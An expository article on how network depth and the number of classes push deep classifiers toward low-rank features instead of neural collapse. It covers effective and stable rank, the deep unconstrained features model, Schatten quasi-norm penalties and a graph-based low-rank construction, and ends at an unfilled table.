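# Low-rank bias in deep classifiers: how depth and the number of classes shape the rank of learned features

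## Rank, class means and neural collapse

A deep neural network classifier turns each input into a list of numbers, its features, and transforms them layer by layer until a final layer produces one score per class. After long training, the features of the different classes often have lower rank, meaning they span fewer independent directions, than they would under neural collapse, the symmetric arrangement that theorists had expected to be optimal. This happens more readily in deeper networks and with more classes. In *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) proved that in a standard model of such networks, lower-rank features can achieve a lower training loss than neural collapse.

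### Class means and three measures of rank

Suppose there are $K$ classes with $n$ training examples each. The network maps an example to $K$ numbers, called logits, and predicts the class with the largest logit. Gradient descent reduces a loss by adjusting the weights, which are the entries of the matrices that connect the layers, in small steps. The loss here is either squared error or cross-entropy. Squared error compares the logits with a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Cross-entropy applies the softmax function to the logits, which exponentiates them and rescales the results to sum to one, and then takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's value.

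The class mean at a given layer is the average feature vector of one class. If the layer is $d$ units wide, the $K$ class means form the columns of a $d \times K$ matrix. The rank of this matrix is the number of independent directions the class means span. Any matrix acts on vectors by rotating or reflecting them, stretching them along perpendicular axes, and rotating or reflecting them again. The stretching factors are its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, and the rank equals the number of them that are not zero.

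That count is awkward for trained networks, where small residues keep nearly every singular value slightly above zero. Researchers therefore use continuous substitutes. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, measure effective rank, which treats the singular values as shares of a total and takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$R_{\text{eff}}(A)=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

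It equals the rank when the nonzero singular values are all equal and falls towards 1 as a single one dominates. Stable rank is $\|A\|_F^2/\|A\|_2^2$. Here the squared Frobenius norm $\|A\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries, which is also the sum of the squared singular values, and the spectral norm $\|A\|_2$ is the largest singular value. A diagonal matrix with entries 4, 1, 1 and 0 pulls the three measures apart, and so does the same matrix with its last entry nudged to 0.01:

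| Singular values | Rank | Effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 2.38 | 1.125 |
| 4, 1, 1, 0.01 | 4 | 2.41 | 1.125 |

The small perturbation raises the rank by one but adds almost nothing to the other two measures. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) explains that stable rank is called "stable" because it is insensitive to such perturbations.

Effective ranks from different papers are comparable only if they were computed from the same kind of matrix. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) uses the covariance matrix of the features, whose singular values are, up to a constant factor, the squares of the singular values of the centred features. Squaring increases the relative differences between them. For example, singular values of 4, 1 and 1 become 16, 1 and 1, and the effective rank drops from 2.38 to 1.53.

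### What collapses in neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training classifiers after the training error had reached zero. Across three network architectures and seven standard datasets they saw four regularities emerge together:

- NC1: the features of all examples of a class converge to their class mean.
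- NC2: once the average of all the class means is subtracted, the class means have equal lengths and point as far apart from one another as possible.
- NC3: the rows of the last weight matrix line up with these centred means.
- NC4: the classifier ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest.

The shape in NC2 is a simplex equiangular tight frame, "simplex" for short. For three classes, the columns of this matrix give it:

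$$S=I_3-\tfrac13\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&-1\\-1&2&-1\\-1&-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The cosine between any two columns is $-1/2$, so they point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. The columns sum to zero, so any two determine the third and the rank is 2. Four classes give a regular tetrahedron, with cosine $-1/3$ and rank 3. For $K$ classes, the cosine is $-1/(K-1)$ and the rank is $K-1$. The nonzero singular values are all equal, so the effective rank and the stable rank are also $K-1$.

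With squared error the number is $K$ instead, if the network has no biases (constants that a layer adds to its outputs). The logits of the $K$ classes then have to approximate the $K$ one-hot vectors, which form the identity matrix, and this matrix has rank $K$. Tirer and Bruna (2022), in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, solved this case exactly for a single layer under weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Their simplified model treats the features as free variables and penalises them as well. In it, the class means form an orthogonal frame, which means they have equal lengths and are all at right angles. The logit matrix is the identity shrunk by a factor $1-c$, where $c=K\sqrt{n\lambda_H\lambda_W}$, $n$ is the number of examples per class, and $\lambda_H$ and $\lambda_W$ are the strengths of the penalties on features and weights.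 In one of their experiments, with four classes, fifty examples per class and both penalties at 0.005, $c$ is about 0.14, so the correct logit settles near 0.86 instead of 1. If $c$ exceeds 1, the optimal features and weights are all zero.

Subtracting the average from an orthogonal frame gives a simplex, so the two shapes differ in only one direction. Tirer and Bruna showed that an unpenalised bias in the final layer replaces the class means' component in that direction. Each entry of the bias becomes $1/K$, and the class means form a simplex of rank $K-1$. Cross-entropy leads to the simplex even without a bias, because adding the same constant to all $K$ logits of an example leaves the softmax output unchanged. A component in that direction therefore cannot improve the fit and only increases the weight decay penalty.

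Later experiments looked for the same structure further back in the network, where it goes by the name of deep neural collapse (DNC). In their summary of this work, Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert (2023), in *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model*, report that at the end of training the logarithm of the within-class variability falls roughly linearly with depth, and that other measurements found all the collapse properties in several layers, at least to some extent. How far back the full geometry reaches is less clear. When Tirer and Bruna trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the structured arrangement appeared only in the deepest features. (The similar phrase "rank collapse" also names a different effect, the loss of rank that depth causes in networks with random weights before any training.)

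### The deep unconstrained features model

Nearly all the theory replaces most of the network with free variables. A modern network has enough weights to map its training examples to almost any features, so the unconstrained features model (UFM) leaves out the layers that produce the features and optimises the features directly. The original version kept one weight matrix. The 2023 paper by Súkeník and colleagues extended it to any number of nonlinear layers, and this version is called the deep UFM.

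Let $H_1$ be the $d\times nK$ matrix whose columns are the free features, and let $W_1,\dots,W_L$ be the weight matrices that follow. With linear layers the logits are the columns of

$$Z=W_L W_{L-1}\cdots W_1H_1,$$

a product of $L+1$ factors. The nonlinear version inserts a ReLU, the function that replaces negative entries with zero, between successive weight matrices. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$ the loss is

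$$\mathcal L_\lambda=g(Z)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(\|H_1\|_F^2+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|W_l\|_F^2\Big),$$

and without it simply $\mathcal L_0=g(Z)$. The fit term $g$ is either squared error, $\frac{1}{2Kn}\|Z-Y\|_F^2$ with the one-hot labels as the columns of $Y$, or the cross-entropy

$$g(Z)=-\frac1{Kn}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp\big((z_{ic})_c\big)}{\sum_{c'}\exp\big((z_{ic})_{c'}\big)},$$

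where $z_{ic}$ is the logit vector of example $i$ of class $c$. Some papers drop the factor $1/(Kn)$, which changes only the scale.

In the linear model with cross-entropy, deep neural collapse means that the logit matrix is a positive multiple of $S$ with each column repeated $n$ times, that all $L+1$ factors share the same nonzero singular values, and that the singular directions of neighbouring factors align. Every factor then has rank $K-1$.

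The model's most obvious omission is the data. The loss does not depend on the inputs, so two almost identical images can receive entirely different features without increasing it. The model therefore does not distinguish easy datasets from hard ones and cannot predict accuracy on new examples. The penalty also acts directly on the features $H_1$, whereas weight decay in a real network acts on the earlier weights that produce them. Garrod and colleagues give this mismatch as one reason to study the model with $\lambda=0$. The linear version also leaves out activation functions in the last $L$ layers, which makes it equivalent to a linear network whose inputs are all at right angles to one another.

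An experiment by Súkeník and colleagues gives some direct evidence for the central assumption. They trained a small deep UFM until it had fully collapsed, froze its weight matrices and attached them to a randomly initialised ResNet20, a 20-layer image network. They then trained only the ResNet on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The collapse disappeared when the random ResNet was attached, but it returned with training. So a real network can learn to produce the features that the model assumes. The test was fairly easy, though, because the frozen layers had already determined what those features should be.

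### Where collapse is optimal

For $L=1$, collapse is the global optimum under weight decay. Zhu, Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, analysed the whole loss surface for cross-entropy. The class means form a simplex at every global minimum, and every other critical point is a saddle with a downhill direction, so there are no suboptimal local minima where descent could get stuck. For squared error, the corresponding optimum is Tirer and Bruna's orthogonal frame.

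For two linear layers with squared error and no biases, Tirer and Bruna proved that both levels of features form orthogonal frames at any global minimum. With a ReLU between the layers, their theorem covers only the deeper level and assumes that the ReLU does not change the sum of the singular values of the optimal features. This assumption held in all their experiments, but Súkeník and colleagues later showed with a counterexample that a ReLU can increase this sum for some matrices. The nonlinear two-layer result therefore relies partly on experimental evidence.

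Tirer and Bruna also suggested that the linear two-layer result would carry over to cross-entropy. Garrod and Keating (2024) showed in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* that it doesn't when there are many classes. They proved that collapse is not a global minimum for $L=2$ when $K\ge 6$, or for $L\ge 3$ when $K\ge 4$. Tirer and Bruna's main experiments on the model used four classes, fewer than the six that the two-layer proof requires.

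Two classes are a special case at any depth. With squared error and ReLU layers, Súkeník and colleagues proved in 2023 that collapse is the only global optimum for $K=2$, unless the penalty is so strong that the all-zero solution does at least as well. The first weight matrix and the free features need not have the full geometry. The proof reduces the loss to a function of the two singular values at each layer, which splits into two identical problems, one for each singular value. Each problem has a unique solution, so the two singular values must be equal, and a two-column matrix with equal nonzero singular values has perpendicular columns. Under cross-entropy, collapse with two classes already has the lowest possible nonzero rank, because the simplex for $K=2$ has rank 1.

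### Minimum, limit and measurement

All of these optimality results concern the global minimum under weight decay. They can show that one arrangement has a lower loss than another, but gradient descent may still end in the one with the higher loss, and in experiments with the deep UFM it often does.

Results about training without weight decay have a different form, because cross-entropy then has no finite minimum. Once every example is on the correct side, scaling up all the weights lowers the loss further, so the weights grow without bound and only their direction can converge. Theorists usually study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. Garrod and colleagues apply a general theorem of Lyu and Li to the deep UFM: if the summed loss ever falls below $\log 2$, any limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution of

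$$\min\ \|H_1\|_F^2+\sum_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (z_{ic})_c-(z_{ic})_{c'}\ge 1\ \text{ for all } i,\,c \text{ and } c'\ne c.$$

The constraint fixes the margin, the smallest gap between the correct logit and any other. The objective is the same as the weight-decay penalty, even though the loss does not include one, which is why theories with and without the penalty often reach similar conclusions. However, the first-order conditions also hold at saddles and local minima, so the theorem does not determine which solution training reaches.

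Even for $L=1$, whether gradient flow on cross-entropy reaches neural collapse stayed open for some time. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, proved that it does, but only for starting weights built from Hadamard matrices, whose entries are all $\pm1$ and whose columns are mutually perpendicular. Their construction requires $K$ to be a power of two. From such a start, the singular directions stay fixed and only the singular values change. With eight or more classes, some of these runs first move away from collapse, by ordinary measures of distance, before they turn back.

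Measured ranks are a third kind of evidence. They come from training with finite steps for a finite time, and they can vary with the random starting weights. They may also be far from the theoretical limit, because convergence to the limiting direction has a rate of only about $1/\log t$ in the training time $t$. Between 100,000 and a million steps, $1/\log t$ shrinks by only a sixth.

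## Why many layers make high rank expensive

With or without weight decay, the deep UFM favours logit matrices that its $L+1$ factors can produce with a small total squared norm. With two factors, the minimum norm needed is proportional to the sum of the logit matrix's singular values, and with many factors it is nearly proportional to the number of singular values that are not zero.

### The cost of a matrix under weight decay

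Suppose first that the $N$ factors are positive numbers $w_1,\dots,w_N$ whose product must be $\sigma$. The average of several positive numbers is at least as large as the $N$-th root of their product. For the squares of the factors, this gives

$$w_1^2+\dots+w_N^2\ \ge\ N\,(w_1^2\cdots w_N^2)^{1/N}=N\sigma^{2/N},$$

with equality when every factor is $\sigma^{1/N}$. For example, the factors 2, 2, 2 and 2 produce 16 at a cost of 16, while 16, 1, 1 and 1 produce it at a cost of 259.

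If $Z$ and its factors are diagonal matrices, each diagonal entry poses this problem separately, so the smallest total is $N\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/N}$. Factors that are not diagonal cannot do better. *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* gives an inequality for products of any number of matrices, and one case of it is

$$\sum_i\sigma_i(Z)^{2/N}\le\prod_{l=1}^N\|W_l\|_F^{2/N}\le\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^N\|W_l\|_F^2,$$

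where the second step again compares an average with a root of a product. A general $Z$ differs from a diagonal matrix only by a rotation or reflection on each side. The outer two factors can absorb these without changing their norms. For any $Z$, then, as long as the inner layers are at least as wide as its rank,

$$\min_{W_N\cdots W_1=Z}\ \sum_{l=1}^N\|W_l\|_F^2=N\sum_i\sigma_i(Z)^{2/N}.$$

The sum on the right is a power of the Schatten quasi-norm $\|Z\|_{S_p}=\big(\sum_i\sigma_i^p\big)^{1/p}$ with $p=2/N$. When $p<1$, it is not a norm because it violates the triangle inequality. For example, with $p=1/2$, the matrices $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$ each have quasi-norm 1, but their sum has quasi-norm 4.

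In *Unified Scalable Equivalent Formulations for Schatten Quasi-Norms*, Shang, Liu and Cheng (2016) proved the identity for two and three factors and stated it for any number. They used it to recover low-rank matrices from incomplete data, replacing an awkward quasi-norm penalty on one large matrix with simple penalties on small factors. Theorists of deep networks use the identity in the opposite direction. They start with ordinary weight decay, which penalizes the factors, and use the quasi-norm to describe its effect on the product.

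The table shows $\sigma^{2/N}$, the amount that one singular value $\sigma$ contributes to the sum. In the deep UFM, $N=L+1$, so $N=2$ is the original model with a single weight matrix.

| Factors $N$ | $\sigma=0$ | $\sigma=0.1$ | $\sigma=1$ | $\sigma=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.32 | 1 | 3.16 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.63 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.79 | 1 | 1.26 |
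| 100 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.05 |

With 100 factors, raising a singular value from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.95 to the sum, while raising it from 0.1 to 10 adds only 0.09. Enlarging an existing direction therefore increases the sum much less than adding a new one. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) notes that the drawback of this closer approximation to rank is that the penalty is no longer convex for $p<1$.

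For large $N$, Garrod and colleagues expand the sum as

$$\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/N}=\operatorname{rank}(Z)+\frac2N\sum_{\sigma_i>0}\log\sigma_i+O(1/N^2).$$

The leading term of the expansion is the rank, and the product of the nonzero singular values distinguishes matrices of equal rank. The expansion assumes that the singular values stay fixed as $N$ grows. A singular value that shrinks like $e^{-cN}$ contributes $e^{-2c}$ at every depth, which is less than the limit of 1 for a fixed nonzero singular value.

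If the layers have different weight-decay strengths $\lambda_l$, the same argument gives a minimum penalty of $\frac N2(\lambda_1\cdots\lambda_N)^{1/N}\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/N}$, so only the constant in front changes. But if any strength is zero, the penalty can be made arbitrarily small, because that layer's matrix can grow while the others shrink towards zero. This is why the result of Súkeník and colleagues requires a penalty on every matrix.

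### The same preference without weight decay

When there is no penalty, Garrod and colleagues separate the size of the layers from their directions. Write $W_0$ for the feature matrix $H_1$, and $\hat W_l$ for $W_l$ divided by its Frobenius norm. Then

$$Z=\Big(\prod_{l=0}^{L}\|W_l\|_F\Big)\tilde Z,\qquad \tilde Z=\hat W_L\cdots\hat W_1\hat W_0.$$

The layer norms grow without bound whichever arrangement training approaches, so arrangements differ in the size of the normalised product $\tilde Z$ and in how well it separates the classes.

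The size of $\tilde Z$ depends on how neighbouring layers fit together. Gradient flow keeps the matrix $W_l^\top W_l-W_{l-1}W_{l-1}^\top$ constant throughout training. For two scalar weights this means that the difference of their squares never changes. If they start at 0.5 and 0.1, then by the time the larger reaches 10, the smaller has reached 9.99. As the norms grow, the initial difference becomes negligible, and in the limit

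$$\hat W_l^\top\hat W_l=\hat W_{l-1}\hat W_{l-1}^\top.$$

Layers that satisfy this condition are balanced: they all have the same singular values, and each layer's left singular vectors are the next layer's right singular vectors. Weight decay also leads to this structure. Garrod and Keating showed that the layers of a linear model with weight decay are balanced in this way at every critical point.

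Now suppose that each balanced factor has $r$ equal nonzero singular values. Since its Frobenius norm is 1, each of them is $1/\sqrt r$. Multiplying $L+1$ aligned factors gives $r$ singular values of $r^{-(L+1)/2}$, and so

$$\|\tilde Z\|_F=\sqrt r\;r^{-(L+1)/2}=r^{-L/2}.$$

Neural collapse has $r=K-1$. Compared with a rival of rank $r$, its normalised product is smaller by the factor

$$\Big(\frac{K-1}{r}\Big)^{-L/2}.$$

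With ten classes and $L=3$, the norm is 0.037 under collapse and 0.354 for a competing solution of rank 2, a ratio of about 0.105. Each extra layer multiplies the norm by $1/3$ under collapse and by 0.71 at rank 2, so the ratio falls to about 0.0005 at $L=10$.

This formula and the Schatten identity express the same fact about a fixed norm budget. Let $B$ be the total squared norm of all $N=L+1$ factors. For $r$ equal singular values $\sigma$, the identity says that $B=Nr\sigma^{2/N}$. Solving for $\sigma$ and multiplying by $\sqrt r$ gives

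$$\|Z\|_F=\Big(\frac BN\Big)^{N/2}r^{-L/2}.$$

The first term is the product of the layer norms, and the second is the norm of $\tilde Z$. The identity gives the smallest budget for a given logit matrix, and the norm formula gives the largest logits for a given budget.

The two settings also become similar when weight decay is very weak. *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap* (2021) shows that, as the penalty strength goes to zero, the optimum of a deep linear network approaches the matrix with the smallest Schatten quasi-norm among those with zero loss. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so a margin constraint replaces the zero-loss condition. Garrod and colleagues use the identity to rewrite their margin problem as minimising $\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/(L+1)}$ over logit matrices with a margin of at least 1.

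### What low rank gives up

If only the norm mattered, the best rank would be 1, but a rank-1 logit matrix cannot classify every example correctly when there are more than two classes. Its columns are all multiples of one vector $u$. A positive multiple predicts the class with the largest entry of $u$ and a negative multiple predicts the class with the smallest, so the matrix can predict at most two classes.

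Rank 2 is enough for any number of classes. If each class has its own unit vector in the plane and the logits are the inner products between these vectors, each vector has inner product 1 with itself and less than 1 with every other, so the correct class always has the largest logit. Garrod and Keating proved that, with enough layers, any fixed arrangement has a higher total loss than a lower-rank one that classifies all the training examples correctly, unless the penalty is so strong that zero is optimal for both. They also showed that, as the number of layers $L$ grows, all but at most two singular values of the normalised logit matrix at the optimum are zero or shrink at least exponentially with $L$, provided weight decay weakens faster than $1/L$. If it weakens more slowly than $1/L$, every singular value of the logit matrix is zero or tends to zero, because a useful solution adds more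 to the weight-decay penalty than it can remove from the cross-entropy, which is at most $\log K$ compared with all-zero logits.

At moderate depth, the disadvantage of low rank is crowding. Ten vectors spaced evenly around a circle are only 36 degrees apart, while any two vectors of a ten-class simplex are 96 degrees apart. A larger norm can make up for a smaller angle, because moving two vectors outwards along fixed directions increases the distance between them. Garrod and colleagues illustrate this with four classes and $L=3$, comparing collapse with a rank-2 arrangement whose logit vectors form a square. When every factor has norm 1, the values are:

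| | Collapse (tetrahedron) | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 3 | 2 |
| Smallest angle between logit vectors | 109.5° | 90° |
| Length of each logit vector | 0.096 | 0.177 |
| Smallest distance between logit vectors | 0.157 | 0.250 |
| Smallest gap between correct and other logits | 0.111 | 0.125 |

The square has better Euclidean separation than collapse, although its angular separation is worse. When the layer norms are large, the loss depends mainly on the smallest logit gap, so the square achieves the lower loss.

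The larger norm of a low-rank arrangement does not always compensate for its smaller logit gap per unit of norm. For ten classes and $L=3$, collapse has 0.105 times the norm of the circle arrangement, but its logit gap per unit of norm is 12.3 times as wide, so its total gap is 1.29 times as large. With one more layer this ratio falls to 0.61, and the circle has the larger gap. Arrangements of intermediate rank reduce the angles between classes less than the circle does, so they can have a larger gap than collapse even at $L=2$ when there are six or more classes. The bias toward low rank also exists at $L=1$, but halving the rank increases the norm only by a factor of $\sqrt2$, which is too little for any arrangement to have a larger gap than collapse.

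As the number of classes $K$ grows, low rank saves more of the Schatten penalty, but a rank-2 arrangement also needs a larger scale to keep its classes apart. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), a study of modular arithmetic, calculates the penalty for $K$ unit vectors on a circle, which has rank 2, and in a simplex. With $p=1/2$, which corresponds to four factors, the penalty for ten classes is 2.99 on the circle and 9.24 in the simplex. For a hundred classes, it is 5.32 and 99.25. This comparison fixes the lengths of the vectors but not the gaps. Going from ten to twenty classes cuts the gap on the circle from 0.19 to 0.05, while the gap in the simplex stays above 1.

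A lower training loss also doesn't necessarily mean a better classifier. Multiplying all the logits by ten makes the softmax outputs more extreme but changes no prediction. Garrod and colleagues describe low-rank solutions as trading discrimination for confidence. In the four-class example, an error that changes the prediction must be at least 82% as long as the logit vector under collapse, but only 50% as long for the square. They suggest that low-rank solutions may therefore overfit more, but this can't be tested in the deep UFM.

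### Linear layers and ReLU layers

The Schatten identity is exact when the logits are a plain product of matrices, which requires the last $L$ layers to be linear. A ReLU between two layers breaks up the product, but it leaves non-negative numbers unchanged. Súkeník and colleagues use this to explain why low-rank bias persists in nonlinear models. They begin with a simplified network that keeps only the last ReLU. The $L$ factors before it form a linear product, so weight decay on them is exactly a Schatten penalty with $p=2/L$ on the pre-activations, the values that enter the ReLU. Restoring the earlier ReLUs changes little if a good solution has non-negative pre-activations in most of those layers, because the ReLUs there leave the solution unaltered and its penalty stays the same.

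The last ReLU actually makes low rank easier, because it can increase the rank:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\ \xrightarrow{\ \text{ReLU}\ }\ \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix on the left has rank 1 and the one on the right has rank 2. With squared error and no biases, the final logits must approximate a matrix of rank $K$. A linear network would need rank $K$ in every layer to do this well, whereas a ReLU network can keep the rank low until the last ReLU raises it.

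This argument shows that some low-rank solutions have the same penalty in a ReLU network as in the linear model, but it does not give the lowest possible penalty in a ReLU network. For cross-entropy, Garrod and Keating instead show that collapse has at least as high a loss in the ReLU model as in the linear model. They then construct a ReLU solution with a lower loss than collapse has in the linear model. Their proof assumes that a ReLU never shrinks the average of the class means relative to the differences between them, which held in their experiments. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) also uses the Schatten identity, to study networks that start to generalise long after they fit their training data. Its theorems cover deep linear networks, and ReLU networks only after the pattern of active and inactive units has stopped changing.

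Some of the geometry of the linear case carries over to networks with ReLUs throughout. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) defines the representation cost of a function as the smallest weight-decay penalty of any network that computes it, or the limit of such penalties for functions that networks can only approximate. With $N$ weight matrices, doubling the function multiplies its representation cost by $2^{2/N}$, as in the linear case. When $N>2$ and there are at least two inputs and two outputs, the average of two functions can have a higher representation cost than either one. Similarly, in the linear case with three factors, $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$ each have a Schatten sum of 1, while their average has a sum of 1.26. But a ReLU network has no single matrix whose singular values determine its representation cost, so theorists of very deep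 ReLU networks use a different notion, the bottleneck rank.

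## Low-rank solutions with squared error and ReLU layers

For squared error, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) used the jump in rank at the last ReLU to construct a solution with a lower loss than collapse. Its earlier layers have a rank of about $\sqrt{2K}$, compared with $K$ under collapse.

### Classes as the edges of a graph

A complete graph joins every two of its $r$ points, called vertices, with a line, called an edge. It has $r(r-1)/2$ edges, and each edge stands for one class, so five vertices give ten classes. We write 12 for the class whose edge joins vertices 1 and 2.

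In the intermediate layers, each unit corresponds to a vertex. It has the same positive value for every class whose edge touches that vertex, and zero for the others. For ten classes, the class means are the columns of this table, multiplied by $1/2$ so that each row has length 1:

| Vertex | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 34 | 35 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
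| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The means of two classes have cosine $1/2$ if the classes share a vertex, such as 12 and 13, and are at right angles if their edges are disjoint, such as 12 and 34. Under collapse, all ten class means would be at right angles and the rank would be 10. Here the rank is 5, because there are only five different rows. One nonzero singular value is $\sqrt2$ and the other four are $\sqrt{0.75}\approx0.87$.

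The name "strongly regular graph solution" comes from a second graph, which has the classes as its vertices and joins two classes if their edges share an endpoint. With ten classes, each class has six neighbours, and two classes have three neighbours in common if they are joined and four if they are not. Because of this regularity, the graph's adjacency matrix $G$ has only three distinct eigenvalues: 6 once, 1 four times and $-2$ five times. The inner products of the class means form the matrix $(2I+G)/4$. Adding $2I$ turns the five eigenvalues of $-2$ into zeros, so the rank drops from 10 to 5.

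For general $r$ the rank is $r$, which grows like $\sqrt{2K}$. With 990 classes, it is 45. If a layer is wider than $r$, several units may hold scaled copies of the same row, provided that the total squared length is the same for every vertex. The free features and the first weight matrix can be any pair that produces the pattern at the lowest penalty, and each later weight matrix is the best one for its input and output.

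### From rank 5 to rank 10

All the intermediate features are non-negative, so the ReLUs there don't change them. But the last hidden features need a higher rank to fit the labels. No ReLU follows the final weight matrix $W_L$, so the logits cannot have a higher rank than these features. Rank-5 logits would miss at least five of the ten directions of the one-hot labels, and the squared-error term would be at least $5/20=0.25$, compared with 0.5 for a network that outputs only zeros.

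The last hidden layer therefore has a different pattern. Each of its units corresponds to a pair of vertices. The unit gives weight $-1$ to those two vertices and $+1$ to the other three, and its value for a class is proportional to the sum of the weights at the two ends of the edge. For the pair 1 and 2, the values are:

| Classes | Vertices shared with 12 | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
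| 12 | two | $-2$ | 0 |
| 13, 14, 15, 23, 24, 25 | one | 0 | 0 |
| 34, 35, 45 | none | 2 | 2 |

Only the classes with disjoint edges keep a nonzero value. There are ten such units, one for each pair. Let $P$ be the $10\times10$ matrix with a 1 wherever two edges are disjoint and a 0 everywhere else. Up to a factor of 2, the last hidden layer is then

$$P-I\ \xrightarrow{\ \text{ReLU}\ }\ P.$$

$P$ has eigenvalues 3, 1 and $-2$, with multiplicities 1, 5 and 4. Subtracting the identity lowers each eigenvalue by 1, to 2, 0 and $-3$, so the matrix before the ReLU has five zero eigenvalues and rank 5. The ReLU sets the $-1$ entries on the diagonal to 0, which adds the identity back and raises the rank to 10.

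The final layer can now recover the labels exactly. For the logit of class 12, it gives weight $1/3$ to unit 12 and to the three units for disjoint pairs (34, 35 and 45), and $-1/6$ to the other six. An example of class 12 activates those three disjoint units, so this logit is $3\times1/3=1$. An example of class 34 activates 12, 15 and 25, so the logit is $1/3-1/6-1/6=0$. An example of class 13 activates 24, 25 and 45, and the logit is again 0. With weight decay, the best final weights are somewhat smaller and the fit is no longer exact.

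### What each layer costs

Scale can move freely from one layer to another, as it did between the scalar factors in the previous section. The smallest total penalty on the features and on all the weight matrices before $W_L$ therefore depends on a product of $L$ numbers, one for each of these factors. Suppose that the smallest singular value of the last hidden features has to be 1. Under collapse, each factor contributes 10, the squared norm of a ten-dimensional identity matrix. In the graph solution with ten classes, the contributions are as follows:

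- The free features and the first weight matrix contribute 4.88 each, the sum of the singular values of the vertex pattern.
- Each weight matrix that only copies the vertex pattern to the next layer contributes 5.
- The matrix $W_{L-1}$, which produces the values before the last ReLU, contributes 50, because it has ten rows of five entries equal to $\pm1$.

The smallest total squared norm is $L$ times the $L$-th root of the product:

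| $L$ | Copying matrices | Product, graph solution | $L$-th root, graph solution | $L$-th root, collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1,190 | 10.6 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 5,950 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | 29,750 | 7.8 | 10 |

Raising the rank at the end increases the penalty, and each copying matrix offsets part of that increase. At $L=3$ there are no copying matrices, and the graph solution has a slightly higher penalty on these factors than collapse. Its total loss is still lower because five of the singular values of $P$ are 2 or 3, which lets the final layer fit those directions more closely with smaller weights.

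With six classes ($r=4$), there is no such compensation. Each edge of the complete four-vertex graph is disjoint from exactly one other edge, so $P$ has a single 1 in every row and all its singular values are 1. The class means after the last ReLU are therefore orthogonal and equal in length, as under collapse, although the earlier layers have rank 4. Such a solution is worthwhile only with at least one copying matrix.

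### How much lower the loss is

Súkeník and colleagues proved that the graph solution has a lower loss than collapse if $L=3$ and $K\ge10$, or if $L\ge4$ and $K\ge6$. The proof requires every layer to be at least $K$ units wide, and weight decay to be weak enough that collapse has a lower loss than the all-zero solution. The number of examples per class and the penalty strengths can otherwise take any positive values.

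Most values of $K$ are not of the form $r(r-1)/2$. For those, the proof uses the largest graph that fits and puts the leftover classes in their own collapsed block. With twelve classes, ten would form the graph solution and two would collapse separately. The losses of the two blocks add, so the combined solution keeps the first block's advantage.

The second part of the theorem describes what happens as the number of classes grows. If the loss of collapse stays below 0.499, then

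$$\frac{\mathcal L_{\text{graph}}}{\mathcal L_{\text{collapse}}}=O\!\left(K^{\frac{3-L}{2(L+1)}}\right).$$

The exponent follows from each layer's contribution to the penalty. For large $K$, each copying matrix contributes a factor of about $\sqrt{2K}$ instead of $K$, while the free features, $W_1$, and $W_{L-1}$ together contribute about $K^3$, the same as under collapse. With $L-3$ copying matrices, the product is therefore of order $K^{(3-L)/2}$ times its value under collapse. Optimizing the balance between the penalty and the fit then gives the $(L+1)$-th root of this ratio.

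The exponent is $0$ for $L=3$, $-1/10$ for $L=4$ and $-1/6$ for $L=5$. Multiplying the number of classes by 100 therefore reduces the bound to 63% of its original value for $L=4$ and to 46% for $L=5$. For $L=3$ the bound is constant, so it does not determine whether the advantage grows, shrinks or stays the same.

The exact loss formulas in the proof settle this for the graph solution. When weight decay is very weak, the ratio of the two losses depends only on $K$ and $L$:

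| | $K=6$ | $K=10$ | $K=45$ | $K=190$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
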